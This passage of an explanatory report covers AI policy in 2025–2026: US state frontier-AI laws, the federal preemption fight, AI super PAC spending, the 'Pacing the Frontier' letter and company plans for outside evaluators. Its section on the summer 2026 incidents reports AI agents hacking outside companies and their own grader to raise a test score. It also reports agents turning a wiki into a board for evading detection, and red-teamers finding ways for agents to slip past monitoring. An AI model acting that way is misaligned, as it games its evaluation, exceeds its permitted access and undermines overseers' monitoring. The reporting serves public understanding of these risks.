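The RAISE Act was similarly weakened. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, wrote it with the state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only if the legislature brought the law closer to California's, so it dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Some descriptions of the law still reflect the older bill. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway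 and colleagues, 2026) says that New York counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens 100 people, and covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs. Both figures match the 2025 version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which takes the amendments into account, describes New York's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those of California and Illinois.

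That shared definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Harm from information that was already public does not count. Loss of control is the main concern of ControlAI and PauseAI, and it is now part of the law in three American states.

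Illinois then restored the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must explain every way the company departed from the law. This makes it harder for a company to publish an impressive plan and ignore it. But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass.

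The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to AnIntent. Lawmakers had first amended it for Republican senators, Anthropic, the campaign group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified who could act as an auditor, protected trade secrets, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and delayed the start by a year, Rewind 93.5 reported. Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) later published a summary of the law that contained no criticism of it, although Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but that many were "captive to special interests", according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The White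 House had shelved an executive order on AI in May, the same month the bill passed, according to Zvi in *AI #170*.

On the four-level scale, the alliance has obtained binding rules, which neither the open letters nor the protest movement has done. It deserves much of the credit, since SB 53 came from the senator it had supported over SB 1047, and New York and Illinois copied much of California's approach. But the rules do little to change the incentives in the two-company game. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. The laws do not let any state stop a training run or keep a model off the market. They are useful mainly because they give information to officials who might want stricter rules, since a company that must report a serious incident within three days cannot easily hide it.

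### The fight over federal preemption

Federal preemption means a national law or order that overrides state laws. AI companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow. The two law firms that analysed SB 315 disagree about how serious this problem is. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three frontier laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case on frontier safety, where the remaining differences are mostly about deadlines, audits and whistleblowers. State laws differ much more in other areas, such as chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes.

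In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without offering any national safety rules in exchange. It threatened so many kinds of law that groups that rarely worked together united against it. Safety organisations such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to protect the frontier AI bills in California and New York. Child-safety campaigners defended laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and unions wanted states to be free to regulate AI at work. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators from all 50 states. Populists on the right, including Steve Bannon, opposed the moratorium as a gift to big technology companies.

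In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money, so that states wanting a share of a new broadband fund would have to suspend their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with him that would have limited the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Child-safety groups and others attacked the compromise as too weak, and Blackburn abandoned it within about a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

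The count exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clear that he had lost. The "tech right", the technology investors and their allies around Trump, also put up little resistance. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht suggests that they stayed out because the issue had become prominent and they expected to lose. The alliance can still take much of the credit, since it made the issue prominent.

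Republican leaders tried again that autumn by seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. State officials objected again, and in December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, confirmed that negotiators had dropped the preemption proposal.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 could not cancel any state law by itself, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains, so it directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states instead:

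- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on free-speech grounds.
- The commerce secretary would list the states with offending laws and declare them ineligible for some federal broadband money, and other agencies would see whether they could use their grants in the same way.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting rule for AI developers.
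- The Federal Trade Commission would explain how existing law on deceptive practices applies to AI, which might help it to act against states that require models to alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers would draft a national law to override conflicting state rules, but leave state laws on child safety and some other subjects alone.

The exception for child safety was politically shrewd. The 2025 moratorium had united parents with AI safety researchers because it threatened protections that each group wanted. A law that left child safety protections in place would give parents less reason to defend SB 53.

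The Center for AI Safety called 2025 a year of "high effort and low yield", in which states had vetoed or diluted the major safety bills while the public battles hardened opposition in the industry and the White House. This was an unusually frank judgement from an organisation whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, and it soon proved right about the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in diluted form. Events in Illinois fit the judgement less well. Seven months after the order, the state adopted the strictest of the three laws without a single vote against it in the House, so the threat to withhold federal money had evidently not deterred its legislators.

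### Two networks of political money

A super PAC may spend without limit on American elections but may not coordinate with the candidates it helps. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network in AI, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override stricter state rules. Its founders copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and the two networks share a strategist. One committee supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and an affiliated nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

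Three households provided almost all the money that the public can trace. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Their donations account for $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed found in the super PACs' accounts. NOTUS reported that, by the network's own count, it and its nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by August Arizona Capitol Times (2026) was calling it a $140 million network. These larger totals probably include pledges or money held by the nonprofits.

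Public First, the network on the other side, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of its leaders, and it too has separate arms for each party. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By the end of June, Public First said it had raised $80 million, with nothing more from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other $60 million came through a nonprofit that need not publish its donors either. In July, Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI regulation.

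By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent more on the elections than their opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The safety side's reliance on Anthropic has also drawn criticism from the left. The Nation (2026) accused both networks of opposing candidates who promised to take on the AI lobby, such as Nida Allam in North Carolina, and called the contest a fight between "Big Tech billionaires". Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules it pays to promote, although those enacted so far also apply to the company.

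### The Bores primary

Leading the Future seemed to be winning at first. In April, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) found that candidates backed by industry groups had won nearly every race the groups had spent money on. Many of these candidates would have won without that spending. The first real test came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in which Alex Bores ran.

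Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Other outside money helped make the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two networks put $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries into this race. Leading the Future was trying to make an example of Bores, and Citation Needed's figures show that almost all of its attack spending went against him.

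Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and whom the industry had left alone, WYSU (2026) reported. The district therefore still chose a supporter of AI regulation, though Leading the Future could say that it had beaten the act's author. The Information reported that both men complained on election night about AI billionaires trying to buy elections. Carson admitted a "tactical defeat" to the publication.

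Carson also said that he would "welcome another fight like Bores", because it had drawn attention to AI safety. In remarks that Encode published, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, answered that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Kovacevich is right that $15 million is a lot to pay for publicity. But the loss is weak evidence that voters will punish a candidate for regulating AI, because the candidate they chose had also regulated it. The effect on politicians is harder to judge, since a state legislator elsewhere might notice only that Bores wrote an AI law and then faced $8 million in attacks.

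### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Citation Needed counted $37.6 million of this from Leading the Future, far less than its fundraising had led people to expect. Bot Mutiny reported that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed a change in tactics to the backlash against AI in both parties.

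Among competitive races, the industry spent the most in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help elect the Republican Darline Graham to the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. Leading the Future's Republican arm also spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana, who conceded. Public First also lost in Florida's 25th district, where its Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer. Leading the Future spent less than a third of that supporting the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won.

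The results are weaker evidence against the AI industry than Public First suggested when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, but Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so Republicans in such races were likely to lose whoever paid for their advertisements. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called, but combined AI money with the much larger sums from cryptocurrency firms.

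A high win rate would not have proved much either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs give modest sums to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and improves the PACs' record. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

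The 41 local ballot measures on AI data centres provide better evidence about voters, because no candidate's party was involved. Voters opposed the data centres in 40 of them. They were voting on electricity, water and land rather than catastrophic risk, but the results help to explain why industry money worked less well than it had for cryptocurrency. Leicht had predicted this in *The Devil You Know*. Fairshake could frighten politicians because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost nothing by giving in. Voters do care about AI, and a candidate whom the industry attacks can boast about it. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Even so, Leading the Future has just over $20 million left for the next campaign, and politicians who remember Bores may still be wary of provoking it.

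### Trading preemption for national rules

Some people who want frontier AI regulated think the alliance has been fighting for the wrong thing. In autumn 2025 Dean Ball, a critic of the superintelligence statement, proposed a federal law that would preempt state laws and set safety rules for frontier developers. Anton Leicht, who had just argued against a mass movement, endorsed the idea. His *A Coalition For The Future* describes the bargain as people discussed it at a conference in Berkeley. Safety advocates would get federal regulation of frontier models, and the technology industry would get rid of a much wider range of state laws. Few of the people he spoke to there would have refused such a deal, but they did not trust each other to keep it, partly because many had been on opposite sides over SB 1047.

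Unlike the state laws, a national law could cover a developer wherever it worked, give federal experts access to classified information about threats, and set fines large enough to matter. For people who care chiefly about extinction, giving up state rules on hiring software may be a small loss. Leicht also argued that the alternatives were getting worse. The tech right had influence over technical questions that few voters followed, but would probably lose it as AI became a popular issue. Its successors might be populists who cared about jobs and children but understood little about frontier AI. In Leicht's view, safety advocates should therefore make a deal with people who did understand it while those people were still in office.

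The alliance, by contrast, expected public concern to grow and better offers to follow. So far, waiting has been a good bet. The 2025 moratorium contained nothing for safety advocates, but by mid-2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a bill that paired preemption with a stronger federal version of the state frontier laws. Leicht's own forecast that industry money would be weak also supports waiting, since a weaker opponent should have to offer more.

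But Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks the alliance could not accept a better offer. Its members, who range from Democratic activists to readers of the right-wing site Breitbart, can agree to block a bill, but he thinks the child-safety groups and unions would never give up their own state laws for rules on catastrophic risk. To accept, the AI safety groups would have to break with these allies when they most needed votes. Even if he is right, the AI safety groups may have had little choice but to join the alliance. They did not have the numbers to defeat the moratorium alone, and if it had passed, there would have been no state laws to trade.

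The federal government might also preempt state laws but fail to enforce the safety rules promised in exchange. Preemption would take effect as soon as the president signed the law, while the safety rules would depend on an agency that a hostile president could deprive of funding. States can keep enforcing their own laws regardless of who is president. Ending preemption if the federal government stopped enforcing the safety rules would address much of this objection, but the industry would be less willing to make concessions for such a deal.

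### Advertisements against a potential ally

Leicht also objects to how the alliance treats politicians who explore a deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan after her draft came out. The advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. By Leicht's account, they did not mention what the draft would do for safety. He admits that he liked the draft and that it was unlikely to pass. He worries that the next legislator who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or jobs may decide it's safer to say nothing.

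He thinks that large election spending has the same effect. If either network backs a candidate, the other has a reason to attack that candidate, and AI dominates the race. Party leaders have started to encourage members of Congress to avoid taking a position on AI at all. In the Bores contest, which Leicht says cost the safety side $19 million, Leading the Future spent well under half as much to oppose Bores, and he lost. Lasher had been the favourite from the start, so the attacks may not have caused Bores's defeat, but the example still discourages donors.

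Here too Leicht would prefer several groups to one large one, with some speaking to Republicans who worry about national security and others to moderate Democrats or populists. These groups would sometimes oppose each other's bills, which he considers healthy while nobody knows which safety policy is best. Employees of AI companies will soon have a lot of money to donate once their companies go public, and he fears that without more groups to choose from, they will give it to the few that exist and provoke a backlash.

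Supporters of a single strong network reply that Democrats will probably lead on regulating technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority for a bill that unions, child-safety groups, the industry and the public all dislike. They therefore consider money for other strategies wasted. Campaign operatives also defend the spending on Bores, arguing that if nobody had helped him, Leading the Future would have gained Fairshake's reputation for ending careers. That is a persuasive reason to defend a legislator under attack, but it doesn't justify attacking Trahan. She had offered the safety groups much of what they wanted, and they could have opposed her on preemption while praising the rest of her draft.

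The state laws offer a possible model for a narrower bargain. All three let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, and Illinois also requires that standard to include audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could therefore give frontier developers a single set of safety rules while leaving in place state laws on children, workers and deepfakes. Unions and parents would have little reason to object, but Leading the Future's donors want much more.

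## AI company staff and leaders who ask for a slower pace

Until 2026, most of the pressure to slow AI came from people who did not build it. That July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI development, and in September several chief executives agreed that progress should be slower. Unlike members of PauseAI or ControlAI, these employees and executives have some control over the work that worries them. They say they need help because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Their critics suspect that they also want protection from competitors.

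### The incidents of summer 2026

According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Two months earlier it had announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years.

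*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay, set out his plan for mandatory testing, but he was not yet asking anyone to slow down. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators inspect and can ground. He thought AI might later resemble nuclear material for weapons and need stricter rules, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the breach that led it to pause training. Its agents had hacked companies including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents acted as a swarm, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

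Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". It isn't clear how much training OpenAI stopped. Zvi understood from a podcast interview with Altman that the halt was at least partial (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

It then emerged that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and turned the wiki into a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

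### What the July letter asks for

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore want the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown.

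Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. A government could therefore grant the whole request by funding verification research and starting some diplomacy, without delaying any models.

Zvi, who endorsed the letter, thinks it was worded well. It refers to "pacing" instead of a pause and does not mention extinction, so people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. Among the signatories, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague promised to fight any permanent pause. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also hid such disagreements, but they matter less here because people can sincerely support preparing for a slowdown whether they expect to need one next year or hope never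 to need one.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter was too soft. He argued that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean agents that break out of a test, while many signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. He also thought the letter's "security measures" would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He compared the situation to a bridge that some engineers give a 2 to 20 per cent chance of collapse and others more than 90 per cent. The authorities would close such a bridge immediately, he argued, and nobody would begin a joint statement about it by praising the commute.

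Soares is right that a politician could read the letter without learning that some of its signatories fear extinction. ControlAI would consider that a serious failure, because it expects uninformed officials to settle for half-measures. But fewer senior people would have signed a blunter letter, and this one made the news because of who signed it.

### Who signed it

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,224 when Zvi wrote about it a day later, and software developer Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The table shows a count from the first evening, which Zvi quotes, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

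| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

Nearly half of the signatures came from Anthropic, and only about 40 of that evening's total came from Meta and all the other companies. The shares of staff who signed are low, but the headcounts include sales and office staff, and the LinkedIn figures are rough. Senior researchers were much better represented. Those who signed included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, several founders of Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Zvi noted that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

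Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed. He had criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement for not explaining how a ban would work. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be "negligent" not to plan how to carry one out. His signature suggests that a call for preparation can win support from people who would not sign a call for a ban.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Their support gives the request more weight in Washington, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence that staff were willing to defy their employers. OpenAI kept its endorsement vague, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

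The letter is hard to reconcile with a position some of the companies had just taken. Stan notes that it appeared only days after the same companies had "championed openness", although according to Willison, Anthropic did not sign the July statement in favour of open-weight models. Once people can download a model, the company cannot take it back, and competitors can build on it. The more capable open models are, the less a slowdown by a few leading companies would achieve.

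### Amodei's three steps

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with him and warned of a risk above 10 per cent. PauseAI's surge in Britain came after that warning.

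Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. He had changed his mind since June for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face breach had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

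The evidence for his first reason is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), although AI was writing most of its production code. But the next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The second reason doesn't depend on the pace of progress, because the breach had already happened.

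Amodei also explained that he had not supported the pause letter's demand in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them to make later models safe, he thought, would have been like studying human psychology with "experiments on bacteria". In 2022, Katja Grace had considered a similar objection, that delay might be worth more once there were advanced systems to study, but had not decided whether it was right. Amodei now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

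This is a reasonable argument for choosing the moment carefully, but someone could make it again every year, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. It supports slowing down now only if dangerous capabilities are close. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on his forecast of six to twelve months, which he gives as a worry rather than a calculation.

His plan has three steps, which the companies and governments need not take in order:

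1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thinks this will need government support, partly for legal reasons.
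3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting where their interests coincide, for example with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The order makes sense in the two-company game because evaluators could show each company whether its rivals were keeping an agreement. But Anthropic has promised only the step that does not itself slow AI development.

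It is also unclear how anyone would know that a company was pacing. Amodei uses the term to mean that companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe and that evaluators confirm this, not that companies halt training. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given country or internationally. An outsider could check for pacing under the second definition by looking at the dates when such AI was developed. Under Amodei's, a company could claim to be pacing while its models improved as fast as ever, if its safety work kept up.

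### Support from rivals and an appeal to the United Nations

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Agreeing with an essay required very little of them. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but his staff had been missing from the July one, so his support made the group more complete. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the leaders' response a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

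Bernie Sanders proposed a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which is far more than any of the AI company staff and leaders wanted. Amodei would let training continue and does not want to give up the American lead.

On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video. Amodei said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman wanted international safety standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for companies and governments to share those reports.

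These requests would make AI easier to monitor but not limit how quickly companies develop it. Both men mainly described slowing down as something their own companies would do when necessary. Altman said OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and was not in a race that prevented it from doing so again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

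Altman's remark does not fit well with the letter OpenAI endorsed in July, whose signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept companies from slowing down alone. The two statements are compatible if Altman meant short delays and the signatories meant long ones. A company could probably pause for a few weeks after a security breach and stay competitive, but not for a year. Even so, the remark weakens the excuse that a company cannot act until everyone else agrees.

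Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that the executives were right to say that preventing disaster could not be left to them. The US disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the US "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. The US position was close to a refusal of the July letter, which had asked the US government in particular for help.

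### Is an agreed slowdown legal?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. If carmakers agreed to improve their engines more slowly, a court would probably treat them as a cartel, and an agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks similar. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed the July letter.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when the other leaders endorsed Amodei's plan, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money. They also cite the July letter's phrase about competitive pressure as an early sign of coordination.

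The plaintiffs object to private agreements between rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. His argument overlaps with the position of PauseAI, which also does not want the companies to regulate themselves.

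The suit has two weaknesses. Public statements of support on the same day are not necessarily an agreement, and nothing Altman, Musk or Hassabis reportedly said set a limit that a company could obey or break. The plaintiffs also need to show harm, which is difficult if the products are still improving quickly. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may now advise its executives not to discuss the pace of development with rivals at all.

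Amodei had foreseen the problem. He wrote that the US government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Huamani reported that Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

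The companies' request seems to have been wider than Amodei's essay suggested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies could be sincere in asking for more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

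The two requests are consistent. A company might want the government to set rules and, until it does, want permission to agree on rules with its rivals. Ferguson would have a stronger point if the companies preferred the exemption to government rules, because an exemption lets them decide how strict to be.

Some critics of the antitrust exemption still want the companies to talk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but propose a way to organise safety talks until the US government takes the lead. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate on safety, which vary in how much protection and oversight they provide. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint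 slowdown for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators.

The experts' answer helps with only part of Amodei's second step. Existing law probably allows companies to share test methods and warn each other about incidents. An agreed limit on progress is harder to defend because it deliberately reduces competition, and guidance from a regulator would not stop subscribers from suing. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself. Companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, and the law would also bind American companies that had refused to join.

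### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks nobody should trust his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race. It had just reported two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei wants governments to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so most of the cost of complying would fall on its competitors. Karpf also wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

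The leading company has a reason to support a slowdown, because it makes the lead last longer. But that cannot explain why Altman and Musk supported the plan too, since companies that are behind should want to keep racing. They might have hoped that Anthropic would slow down more than they did, or thought that agreeing in public would do them no harm. They might also have been frightened by what their own AI agents had done. One day of friendly statements is too little evidence to tell these motives apart.

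Karpf's argument is a better reason to examine the plan's details than to reject it. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which would be an odd request if the company only wanted to hurt its rivals. But the proposal would limit that power to four kinds of risk and let private evaluators do the testing, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a smaller company can.

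The antitrust exemption raises the most concern about self-interest. Voters could see and change rules on mandatory tests, but companies with an exemption could agree in private on how quickly to improve their products. The public would then have trouble telling whether a slowdown was meant to improve safety or save money. Karpf would prefer the government to use its existing powers. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

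### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has carried out the first step of the plan. In October it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees', according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Nolan had reported in September that evaluators would be able to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The final terms are slightly tighter. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

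OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has a defined area of work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the government puts them there and can impose large fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent while working beside people who earn several times as much, because many evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the same company. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic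 could withdraw any authority METR has.

METR's work at OpenAI suggests that outsiders can still be useful. For three weeks, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR published these findings in October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

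That is evidence against the idea that METR only provides cover for the companies. The tests may not have caused the change, because the July breach had already given OpenAI a strong reason to improve its monitoring. Karpf's objection to the lack of legal force also still stands, since OpenAI could have refused to let the researchers in. On the four-level scale, the use of evaluators is a public commitment that two companies have begun to keep, which is more than the open letters achieved. A government could make it binding by requiring access and protecting the evaluators from dismissal.

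### Has development slowed?

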